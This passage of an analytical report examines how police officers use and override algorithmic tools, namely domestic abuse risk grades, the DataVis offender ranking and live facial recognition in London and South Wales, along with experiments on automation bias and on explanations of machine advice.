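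*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) summarises three studies of these grades by Grogger, Tom Kirchmaier and other colleagues. The researchers took about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester between 2014 and 2019 in which a man had abused his female partner, and checked whether the police received another call within 12 months that involved serious violence or a sexual offence.

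In 88.8% of the cases where this happened, officers had not graded the risk as high. The area under the curve, for which a coin toss gets 0.5, was 0.515. For a yes-or-no grade this measure is a simple average:

AUC = (share of dangerous cases graded high + share of other cases not graded high) / 2

Officers graded 11.2% of the dangerous cases high. The average of 0.515 implies that they graded 91.8% of the other cases below high, and so graded 8.2% of them high. A woman who would suffer serious violence was therefore only slightly more likely to be graded high than a woman who would not.

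An earlier paper from the project, *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier, 2020), found that officers were less accurate than a rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. For example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 women suffer a serious repeat attack. A rule that grades nobody as high risk makes 100 mistakes. Officers miss 89 of the 100 women and wrongly grade about 74 others as high risk, making about 163 mistakes. The rule is more accurate but protects nobody, so accuracy alone is a bad way to choose between them.

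The researchers therefore trained random forests to treat a missed victim as 5, 10 or 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Models using the DASH answers reached an area under the curve of up to 0.60 and missed as few as 28% of the dangerous cases. Models using police records of earlier incidents and offences instead reached 0.64 and missed as few as 24%. Adding the DASH answers to the records made little difference.

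The fall in missed cases from 89% to 24% makes the models look better than they are. If the 0.64 and the 24% come from the same version of the model, the equation above implies that it also flagged nearly half of the women who did not suffer a serious attack. No force could give that many people intensive protection. The improvement from 0.515 to 0.64 is a fairer measure and is still substantial.

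### Why officers' grades predicted so little

As with burglary patrols, when help prevents the next attack, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. After Grogger and his colleagues estimated this effect and corrected for it, officers' skill still looked fairly low. They also found that the help had practically no effect on later violence, while charging the man reduced it by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 40%.

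These estimates assume that the recorded facts capture everything that influenced both the officers' decisions and the danger to the woman. Grogger calls this a strong assumption. One of his arguments for it is that anything else officers rely on may be hunches and hazy memories of past cases, which would be unrelated to the real risk. That argument comes close to assuming that hunches are worthless. The uncorrected result doesn't depend on the assumption, and it is still poor.

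The third study examined which details influenced officers and found that they reacted too strongly to alarming ones. A threat to kill the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of later serious violence. For a threat to the children, the difference was about 9 points. Officers also gave weight to rare features that are typical of the worst cases, such as strangling or the use of a weapon. But they overlooked the man's problems with drink or drugs, which were present in nearly 40% of incidents and predicted further violence. The likely reason seems to be that vivid examples come to mind easily, which an officer may well experience as a gut feeling that a case is dangerous.

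The researchers restricted this analysis to officers with at least 100 cases each, and these officers' predictions were still poor. English officers have had little training in assessing risk and almost no feedback on how their grades turned out, so they may have learned very little from a hundred cases.

There are good objections to judging officers by these results. DASH was meant to structure a conversation with the victim, and its high grade means that serious harm "could happen at any time", not that it will happen within a year. Kent and colleagues accept this, but argue that the grade works as a prediction in practice because it decides who gets help. The outcome is also measured by further calls to the police, so a woman too frightened to call again counts as safe. A model trained on police records has an advantage in predicting this outcome, because it is drawn from the same kind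 of records.

Even so, the results agree with most of the research since Meehl. Kent and colleagues cite a recent review of 31 studies that compared risk assessment tools directly with unaided judgement, and the tools were generally more accurate. Grogger would replace officers' grades with an algorithm. He doubts that training officers would be enough, since an algorithm can read chest X-rays better than almost two-thirds of radiologists, who have at least eight years of medical training. London police recruits, by comparison, spend 16 weeks in the classroom, covering every aspect of the job.

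### How a risk score protects the officer who uses it

Officers may want a score for reasons other than its accuracy. For *Algorithmic policing* (2022), Marciniak interviewed seven members of an unnamed, mid-sized English force in 2018 about software he calls DataVis, which ranks everyone in its database of suspects and offenders.

DataVis multiplies two numbers. One estimates the risk of reoffending from the number, type and timing of a person's offences over the past two years. The other is the harm he has done over his whole career, with 100 points for a murder, 40 for a burglary and so on:

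Score = risk of reoffending × total harm points

A man with five burglaries has 200 harm points, so if his reoffending value is 0.3 (an invented figure), he scores 60. Old harm never drops out of the total, so a recent minor offence can push someone with a serious but distant past up the list.

The officers liked having the list because they had too many offenders to watch. One offender manager said the software brought up people his team might not have noticed. In one case, the score was a better guide than the impression of the officers who attended. A chief inspector described an argument between two brothers in which those officers had not recognised the danger. The score was very high, and when a colleague looked into it, the history suggested that one brother might well stab the other. The force put much stricter safeguards in place.

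But the same chief inspector feared that something terrible would happen and somebody would say of the score, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Before the force had DataVis, an officer who missed one dangerous man among thousands could say that nobody could have known, but that was harder to say once the man's name was on a ranked list.

An officer who follows the score can defend his decision even when the score is wrong. If he concentrates on the people with the highest scores and someone with a low score commits a murder, he can show that he followed the force's priorities. If he leaves a high scorer alone because he has met the man and thinks he has settled down, and the man then commits a murder, he has only his impression to set against the warning, even though he may have been equally careful and equally unlucky in both cases.

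Marciniak found that officers in meetings about how to use staff had to justify their decisions by reference to the scores, especially when they decided to ignore one. This wasn't necessarily difficult. The chief inspector described a high score that was due entirely to old offences, and said, "fine at least we looked at it and made that decision". An officer who has opened the file and noted a reason also has some protection. Having to justify decisions therefore discourages officers from dismissing a score without considering it, but need not stop them from disagreeing with it.

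Officers did disagree with the scores. One woman reached the most-wanted list because police had arrested her and more than 20 other people during a murder inquiry. They never charged her, and officers took her off the list. An offender manager pointed out that a single tick box separated suspects from witnesses in the database. A neighbourhood sergeant kept working on drug use and minor offending in the town centre, which residents cared about but which produced few high scores. He valued local officers who could explain why the data missed something.

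Police also still relied on gut feeling where the score could not settle a decision. The force did not have the staff to deal with every high scorer, and new names reached the top every couple of weeks, although working with one person took three to six months. The chief inspector said there was no policy on whom to drop, and that he went by "gut instinct". He had to leave some high scorers alone and hope that he would not later be asked about any of them.

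Marciniak interviewed enthusiastic users recommended by a manager, and he did not observe their meetings. Less confident officers may find it harder to ignore a score. Like the PRECOBS operators, the interviewees said they feared blame, but Marciniak gives no example of the force punishing an officer.

### What easier overrides would let in

A detective chief inspector told Marciniak about a woman who received threats in the post. Somebody then left dead animals and notices saying she would be killed, and later stabbed her. Her case had no history in the database, so it did not stand out in DataVis. Officers who track such cases from experience add information that the score lacks, and a force should want them to be able to act on it.

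If the force accepts experience as a sufficient reason to overrule the algorithm, it also makes overruling easy for an officer who overrates every threat to kill or who simply dislikes a family. Research reviewed by Kent and colleagues suggests that unaided judgements of risk can vary with the sex and ethnicity of both the officer and the person being assessed. An algorithm trained on police records can repeat the same prejudices, as the concern about HART and poorer areas illustrates, but outsiders can test one model more easily than hundreds of officers.

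The Durham and Manchester studies may underrate officers' overrides because they required officers to judge everybody, including people about whom they had no particular view. An officer who could accept most scores and override a few would presumably choose the cases he knew most about. Grogger is not convinced, and cites research in other fields in which people usually did worse when they overturned an algorithm's recommendation.

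Asking officers for a reason helps to separate the two kinds of override, because the threats in the post and the mistaken arrest are both easy to write down. It doesn't exclude prejudice, since an officer who dislikes a suspect can usually find something to write about his attitude or friends. Some officers also have sound hunches that are hard to explain. To identify them, a force could use Durham's method of collecting forecasts that officers make without seeing the score. With enough forecasts from each officer, this would show whose disagreements deserve more weight.

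A force could also make overrides easy in only one direction, as Spain does. Whether this is wise depends on how the output affects the person. Kent and colleagues point out that false alarms may be acceptable when they lead to extra help for a victim but not when they lead to detention. In Greater Manchester, where officers missed most of the women in serious danger, a rule that let them add protection but not remove it would be easy to defend. The same rule would have done harm in Durham, because officers who could only raise a forecast could not have offered Checkpoint to the many people HART wrongly rated high risk.

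## Live facial recognition in London and South Wales

Operators who check face matches can justify overruling the algorithm more easily than most of the officers described so far. They compare a photograph of a wanted person with one of somebody who has just walked past a police camera. If only one of the faces has a mole, they can give that as a reason to reject the match, and any colleague can check it. Rejecting a match also doesn't reduce a victim's protection, whereas lowering a risk score might. If operators still accept matches that they have grounds to doubt, a lack of reasons they can state can't be the only thing that makes algorithms hard to overrule.

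### From watchlist to street stop

Before a deployment, the police draw up a *watchlist* of people they are looking for, mostly using custody photographs. Software turns each face into a set of numbers. Cameras then film a stretch of pavement, and the software converts every face it can read there in the same way and compares it with the watchlist. Each comparison produces a *similarity score* between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold the police have chosen, the software issues an alert with both pictures.

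An operator then decides whether the match is credible. In the trials that Fussey, Davies and Innes (2020) describe in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, two operators usually sat in a van and told a team on the street whom to stop. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) now leaves the decision to specially trained "Engagement Officers", according to the judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

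The score measures how alike two faces are, not how likely it is that the police have found the right person. The likelihood of a correct match also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023, with a threshold of 0.6 and 10,000 names on the watchlist, and found about one false match for every 6,000 faces. At that rate, 12,000 passers-by would set off about two false alerts. If the software also recognises one wanted person, one alert in three is right, but if it recognises 20, then 20 alerts in 22 are right. An operator could see the same score in either case.

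Police can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but more wanted people then pass unnoticed. South Wales Police raised its threshold from 0.55 to 0.59 during its trials. A force that does this discards borderline matches before anyone has looked at them, much as the senior PRECOBS operators did when they tightened their settings.

### What London's operators did with the alerts

The Met held ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, and researchers watched the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey and colleagues' figures for these six total 43 alerts. Operators judged 27 credible, and identity checks confirmed nine.

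*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), the first report on the same deployments, gives 42 matches, 26 judged credible and eight correct. Each total is one lower than in the later table, which may include a correct match from the four, out of 46, that the report excluded as ineligible for analysis. The text of the later article still refers to 26 credible alerts out of 42. The difference is too small to matter, and the report gives more detail about what happened next.

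Operators rejected 16 of the 42 matches and tried to have the other 26 people stopped. Four of them disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. The system had identified eight of those 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Nobody checked the identity of the other 20, so some of the 16 people whose matches operators rejected may have been on the watchlist. Police check a person's identity only if the operator accepts the match, so rejected face matches, unlike rejected burglary alerts, are a poor test of an operator's judgement.

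Even if all 16 rejections were right, the operators caught slightly more than half of the false matches (16 of 30), leaving aside the four people lost in the crowd. If any of the 16 people they rejected were wanted, the share was smaller.

A police commander might defend the operators' readiness to intervene. If missing a violent suspect is at least five times as bad as stopping an innocent person for a few minutes, then, as in the burglary example, a stop is justified when the chance of a correct match is above one in six. Eight correct matches out of 42 is 19%, which is above that threshold, so by this reasoning the police should have stopped everyone the system flagged.

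But 19% is the average for all alerts, and an alert is less likely than average to be correct if the operator can see that the two people have different coloured eyes. The commander's decision also takes up other people's time. A wasted patrol loses the force an hour of work, whereas a mistaken stop mostly harms the person stopped, and a force can easily underestimate that harm.

### Why Cardiff's operators rejected 97% of alerts

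South Wales Police used facial recognition in Cardiff around the Champions League final, from 31 May to 3 June 2017. The system produced 2,632 alerts, and operators judged 78 of them credible.

Many of the alerts were poor because the photographs were of poor quality. The force had collected them from British, Spanish, Italian and other European police, and their quality varied greatly. Some came from surveillance operations and showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads, which changed the apparent shape of their faces. The system was also slow. Fussey and colleagues noted that one alert appeared 90 seconds after the person had passed the camera. The Met used a threshold of 0.55 throughout its trials, and South Wales started with the same value, so the threshold doesn't explain why Cardiff had so many more alerts than London.

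With more than 650 alerts a day, the operators could not have sent a team after each one. Even at a boxing match that October, which produced 60 alerts, two alerts came almost together and no team was free to deal with both. The London system produced about seven alerts a day, so an operator could accept every one without running out of officers.

The other South Wales deployments suggest that the number of alerts matters. The next table groups them by number of alerts and leaves out a royal visit that produced none.

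| Deployments | Alerts | Judged credible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, Cardiff | 2,632 | 78 | 3% |
| Three other South Wales events with more than 40 alerts each | 199 | 40 | 20% |
| Seven South Wales events with 3 to 20 alerts each | 69 | 40 | 58% |
| Six London deployments | 43 | 27 | 63% |

When South Wales operators received only a few alerts, they accepted nearly as large a share of them as London operators did. The difference between Cardiff and London may therefore have less to do with the two forces than with how many alerts operators received.

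However, the events with the most alerts probably also had the least accurate ones. Two of the three events in the second row were series of rugby internationals, many of them on dark winter evenings when the cameras worked badly. Operators may have rejected more matches because more were obviously wrong. The force also upgraded its software partway through the trials. The seven small events differed widely, from a concert where operators accepted all six alerts to one where they rejected all five. Fussey and colleagues did not group the events this way and saw no particular pattern in the results.

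Incorrect alerts and frequent alerts would affect operators similarly, because both give them practice in rejecting matches. One South Wales operator became frustrated when his van produced no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests, and he became less inclined to trust the system. In London, operators accepted all five alerts at Stratford, but checks confirmed none of them. Operators first rejected a match on the third day researchers observed, and rejections then became slightly more common.

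Cardiff is not a model of human oversight, however. The stream of false matches bored and annoyed the operators there, and after dismissing many wrong faces, an operator may dismiss the right one too. Nobody knows how many wanted people were among the 2,554 matches they rejected.

### How doubtful matches led to stops

Fussey and Murray list a "presumption to intervene" among the problems with the London trials. It was most obvious when the operators in the van disagreed. In London they always sent officers to stop the person, while operators in South Wales sometimes let the person go.

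How operators settle disagreements can determine whether a second opinion helps. If two operators judge independently and each has an even chance of noticing that a match is false, they will reject 75% of false matches when either can reject a match alone. When both must agree, they will reject only 25%, fewer than the 50% a single operator would reject. The same arithmetic applies to European rules on biometric checks, which also rely on a second person in some cases.

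South Wales trainers told operators to ignore the similarity score and look at the faces. But operators commonly read scores aloud, especially high ones, and researchers thought the scores regularly affected operators' judgement. In several London cases, a high score settled the decision to stop somebody.

The score contains information, so an operator who uses it isn't necessarily irrational, but he may count it twice. The alert already means that the software scored the faces as similar, and the operator's job is to add a separate judgement. If a high score persuades him that two noses look alike, he only repeats the software's result. Laboratory studies of face matching have tested how far a machine's label can sway people in this way.

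Some operators also considered the offence the person was wanted for. This is a good reason to accept a greater risk of stopping the wrong person, but it does not affect whether the faces match.

Before two of the London deployments, officers heard at briefings that the technology was almost infallible. One officer called it "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Even if this had been true and the system had never missed a wanted person, it could still have flagged any number of innocent people.

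Operators also had very little time to assess matches. During the first Soho deployment, the system flagged a man in Leicester Square. The operator's radio and tablet both failed, so he leaned out of the van to try the radio again, then ran after the man, who had already crossed most of the square. It became clear only afterwards that the man on the watchlist had moles on his face and eyes of a different colour. These differences were strong reasons to reject the match on his screen, but the operator had to decide almost at once.

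Fussey and colleagues argue that placing the street team close to the camera leaves officers little time to think and encourages them to intervene. At Stratford, at the end of a quiet day, the system flagged a passer-by as a woman wanted for serious firearms offences. The team stood so close to the camera that she had passed them and entered a crowded shopping centre before they could act. They eventually found her, but she was not the wanted woman. Fussey and colleagues also suggest that operators may have welcomed an alert as a relief from boredom after hours of watching a screen.

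Suspicion also started with the software. Detective McFadden built up his own reasons before he stopped anyone, whereas an officer who receives a face match starts with a named suspect and an offence, and has to find reasons to doubt the match. Fussey and colleagues describe such officers as intermediaries who interpret and act on a suggestion from the computer. The officers themselves may have observed the person for only a few seconds.

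Fear of blame seemed important in the burglary units but explains less here. When an operator wrongly rejects a match, the wanted person gets away and usually nobody learns of the mistake, whereas an innocent person who is wrongly matched knows about it and may complain. Operators who wanted only to protect themselves might therefore have rejected more matches than they did. They may still have feared that someone they let go would hurt somebody and that the alert would come to light, but Fussey and colleagues don't report this as a motive.

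### How often alerts are wrong today

The Met's system has changed a great deal since these trials. The force has used facial recognition as a regular policing tool since January 2020. It has kept the threshold at 0.64 since July 2024, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable. Its watchlists averaged 15,537 names between September 2024 and May 2025, while the longest in the six London trials had 2,401. Over those same months in 2024 and 2025, the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments.

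Holgate and Farbey report that, by the Met's count, 2.1% of alerts from 1 January to 10 September 2024 were false, or one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The Met counted none of the 453 alerts in the rest of 2024 as false, and it counted 12 false alerts from January to 10 October 2025. These figures are much better than those from the trials, though the comparison isn't exact. The judges do not say how the Met classified people whom officers never stopped, who accounted for nearly half of the matches in London's trials.

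Greater Manchester Police also report a low error rate, with one person misidentified in more than a million scans, according to *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* on the trade news site Biometric Update. At a carnival in August 2026, the force had 34 alerts and made 11 arrests. Many of the other alerts concerned registered sex offenders whose conditions officers wanted to check, so an alert without an arrest isn't necessarily a mistake.

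A facial recognition system can make few errors per face scanned and still give operators unreliable alerts. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) says that British Transport Police scanned more than half a million commuters in trials that year and received one alert, which was wrong. On those figures, the system raised a false alert for fewer than one in 500,000 faces, but an operator who trusted its only alert would have been wrong.

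None of these figures is an acceptance rate. The closest is in the judgment, which reports that four of the Met's 12 false alerts in 2025 led to no contact between the police and the person. So officers caught at most a third of the false matches before approaching anyone, compared with at most about half in the trials. Twelve cases are too few to show that operators have become less critical, and the figure doesn't cover correct matches that they rejected. A force could count both correct and mistaken rejections by briefly keeping a record of rejected alerts and asking someone else to compare the pictures without time pressure.

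Better software also changes how much weight an operator should give to a doubt. Suppose he has the impression that the faces differ, and that, like the cue in the burglary example, this impression is four times as likely when the match is false as when it is correct. In the London trials, checks confirmed about one alert in five, so the odds that a match is right are 1 to 4. The impression lowers them to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If only 2.1% of alerts are false, the odds start at about 47 to 1, and the same impression lowers them to about 12 to 1, so the match is still 92% likely to be right.

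An operator who sensibly rejected a match on that impression in 2018 would therefore usually be wrong to do so in 2024. A difference in eye colour would be much stronger evidence and could justify a rejection in either year. Operators who keep finding their vaguer doubts mistaken will presumably stop acting on them, and the few people the software does misidentify may then find it harder to be believed.

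### Shaun Thompson's stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after he walked past the Met's cameras and the software matched him to his brother. Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols the streets to keep young people out of gangs and violence. His brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The brother had allegedly broken his bail conditions after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

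The men are brothers, and the software correctly rated their faces as similar. But a high similarity score could not have helped the officers decide which brother was in front of them.

According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They confirmed his identity from a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and ended the stop after considering information about his brother on the Police National Computer.

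Big Brother Watch, which supported Thompson's legal case, gives a harsher account. Its *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* says he showed the officers several identity documents, but they repeatedly demanded fingerprints and inspected him for scars and tattoos. It says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, while the group's earlier *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says almost 30. The court did not have to decide between these versions.

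No account gives the officers' reasons for not accepting the documents at once. They may have thought that a wanted man could carry his brother's passport, and that the photograph would prove little if the two looked alike. Scars, tattoos and fingerprints would have been better evidence. About 98% of the Met's alerts were right in that part of 2024, so the officers also had good grounds for speaking to him in the first place.

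Those are reasons to ask Thompson a few questions, but they are less convincing as reasons to threaten him with arrest once the officers had doubts and he had offered proof of who he was. The officers responded to their doubts by demanding more evidence from him, when they could have questioned the match. In effect, Thompson had to give them a reason they could state for overriding the software. The police already held the information about his brother that helped to end the stop, which might have been much shorter if they had looked at that information first.

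The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement, and in return he dropped the part of his claim about the stop itself. The money came from the force, not the officers, but the settlement shows that wrongly accepting a match can be expensive for the police when the person they stop is able to sue.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued with a challenge to the policy the Met introduced in September 2024, several months after the stop. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026.

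The main issue in the case was whether the Met's policy was clear enough to count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. A policy fails this test if it leaves officers so much discretion that the use of a power depends on their will rather than on rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police on this ground, because its policies did not properly limit whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the Met's policy has the limits the South Wales policies lacked. The Met may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important infrastructure, or where it has specific intelligence about a wanted person. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate.

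The claimants objected that the police could choose a crime hotspot partly on "operational experience", which they considered too vague. The judges disagreed. They took the phrase to mean the Met's collective knowledge of policing London, which officers had to use to judge whether an area was in the top quarter locally for its crime rate or for how fast that rate was rising. They called this a "far cry" from an individual officer's hunch. So the court accepted experience as a basis for a decision where the institution backed it and had tied it to a criterion. An operator who thinks a face looks wrong usually has neither institutional backing nor a criterion to apply.

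The court was not asked whether the Met's use of facial recognition is proportionate, whether it works, or whether the officers treated Thompson lawfully. The claimants did not bring a case under the public sector equality duty, and the judges found their argument about racial discrimination too thin to affect the result. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case* (Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues) also stresses how limited the issues were.

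The case also did not test how operators decide whether to believe an alert. Fussey and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the 2020 ruling, which dealt with discretion over watchlists and locations but not with officers' discretion in confirming a match. Both cases were about whether the police had too much freedom to use the cameras, whereas the London trials suggest that operators may reject the system's alerts too rarely.

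The Met's policy forbids officers to treat a stop as the automatic result of an alert, and they should not take an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. But it also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their assessment of the match and of any risk. This could mean that officers should approach people only after deciding that the match is good. An officer in a hurry might instead read it as the old presumption to intervene, since he needs a specific reason only if he decides not to approach someone.

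### The appeal and the proposed law

Thompson wants to appeal, with the support of Big Brother Watch. The group was still raising money for the appeal at the end of April (Big Brother Watch, *Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). It is unclear whether he has since obtained permission.

The government has promised legislation. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 responses, many of which argued that the police should use such technology only exceptionally. On 4 November 2026, it announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the watchdog will be able to pause deployments, and forces will have to show from independent tests that their software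 is not biased by age, sex or race. The government also plans a code of practice. The policing minister said in October that the framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill, so these are still proposals and the Met continues to work under its own policy.

Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when the police break them, and that the government is expanding the use of the cameras fivefold before the safeguards exist. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also intends to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement. If this leads to longer watchlists, operators will have more false matches to catch. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, lengthening the watchlist from 1,000 names to 10,000 raised the false match rate from about one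 in 60,000 faces to one in 6,000.

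## Experiments on how people treat machine advice

Some operators in the London vans and the German burglary units accepted outputs they had reason to doubt. Dutch police officers in an experiment seemed much less deferential.

### Dutch officers and the escape routes

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an online survey that reached about 400 street-level officers in the spring of 2021. The final sample was 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios in total. In each scenario, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept fleeing suspects, and an imaginary program, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them. The suspects were burglars on a scooter with a German number plate, robbers leaving a cash machine in a fast car, or a man driving away after a stabbing.

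The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place experience would favour. Officers said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway, so only the place near the motorway fitted their judgement. The researchers randomly varied which place the program recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for the place near the motorway was that robbers often flee that way, and the reason for the other place was that officers there could stop the suspects from escaping into the next town.

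Officers then answered five questions about how far they trusted the recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicted with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers put more trust in recommendations that agreed with their own judgment, by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). This is a modest difference, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The reasons made a difference of only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers using such advice are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, meaning that they follow it selectively.

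The result counts against the idea that officers believe a recommendation simply because a computer made it. But officers did not distrust the conflicting advice either, since its average rating was still well above the middle of the scale. Trust also had little effect on where they went. One of the article's statistical models relates trust to *p*, the probability that an officer followed the recommendation:

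log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.905 + 0.243 × trust

This gives 57% at the average trust in conflicting advice (4.87) and 59% at the average for agreeing advice (5.25). The difference in trust therefore accounts for only about two percentage points in how often officers followed the program.

The same equation implies that officers followed about 58% of all recommendations. If they had relied only on their own judgement, they would have gone where the program suggested only about half the time, because slightly more recommendations conflicted with that judgement than agreed with it. So the advice seems to have influenced some officers.

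An earlier account of the experiment, Selten's (2021) master's thesis *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, reports what a control group chose when shown both places without a recommendation. These officers clearly preferred the expected place after the robbery and the stabbing but split evenly over the burglary, so in one of the three scenarios officers had no shared judgement for the program to contradict.

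In the stabbing scenario, only 8% of the control group chose the unexpected place. Significantly more officers chose it when the program recommended it without giving a reason, which looks like automation bias. But each group had only about 24 officers, so 8% is two people. Across the three scenarios, advice that matched expectations made officers significantly more likely to choose the expected place, while conflicting advice had no significant effect.

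Officers who trust advice more when it agrees with them may not be biased. In an invented example, an officer picks the right one of two places 80% of the time, a program does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the program is right only 37% of the time. An officer who knew this would be right to trust the program less when it contradicted him. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment can't distinguish this officer from one who refuses to learn.

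### When people follow a machine that is wrong

In experiments where the task has a right answer, people often make mistakes because they rely on a machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some worked with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the other instruments were always right. People with the computer did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed problems that it failed to flag, and they followed some recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

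Participants in that experiment could have justified rejecting a bad recommendation by citing a dial reading. The burglary analyst who feels that a break-in isn't part of a series has no such evidence, so her difficulty is different. The flight task suggests that some operators would miss errors even if they always had good evidence, because they would not look at it.

Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university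 education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the advice was sometimes wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

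The public had little to lose by changing their minds when given advice, because in the practice rounds they were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The cadets were right 77% of the time. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also differed from the public in nationality, selection and military training, and took the test three years later, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

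Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. They count 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer may therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

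The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, though it is sensible only if the description is true. Some London officers heard before a deployment that facial recognition was almost infallible, and a well-trained officer might have taken that description seriously.

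### How a label changes a face match

Face matching is the easiest police task to imitate in a laboratory. For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings by about one step on the response scale. The volunteers trusted computers more than people to identify faces, but labels attributed to a person influenced them just as much.

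The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before the volunteers called them a match, but not how well the volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs. Psychologists describe this with *signal detection theory*. Each pair gives the viewer an impression of similarity, which is usually stronger when both pictures show the same person, and the viewer calls the pair a match if the impression is above some cut-off.

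This example again uses invented numbers. Impressions average 0 for pairs of different people and 2 for pairs of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The next table shows what happens when a label moves the cut-off by half a point.

| Label | Cut-off | Correct matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| None | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
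| "Same" | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |

The bottom row always applies to an operator of live facial recognition, because the software shows him only pairs it has already judged to be the same person. In this example he accepts almost twice as many false matches as he would without the label. Telling him to look harder may not help much, since the label did not reduce the volunteers' ability to tell the faces apart.

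Lowering the cut-off can be rational, however. If 98% of alerts are correct, as in London in 2024, and both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator with the skill in this example makes the fewest errors with a cut-off of about −0.9. He then accepts nearly all the correct matches but catches only 18% of the false ones. For him to catch more, the force would have to tell him that stopping the wrong person is much worse than missing a wanted one, or give him better evidence than two photographs.

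### Whether explanations help operators disagree

Many researchers hope that a program's outputs will be easier to challenge if it explains them. The reasons given in the Dutch experiment didn't noticeably affect trust, but each was only a sentence long. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested much fuller explanations. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and later 180 people with no police experience. They chose retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to join a study during the debate about the European Union's AI Act.

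Participants chose where to send a patrol in eight rounds of up to three minutes each. In each round, they read notes, supposedly from their own police diary and from the intelligence department, and made a choice, then saw an AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Depending on the group, the assistant's choice came with an explanation in text, in pictures or in both, or with no explanation. The explanations gave the factors behind the choice, with a percentage for each, and the assistant's confidence level.

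None of the explanations helped people to follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The retired officers chose the correct place in about four of the eight rounds and the others in about three. By design, the assistant was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so always following the notes would have beaten both averages.

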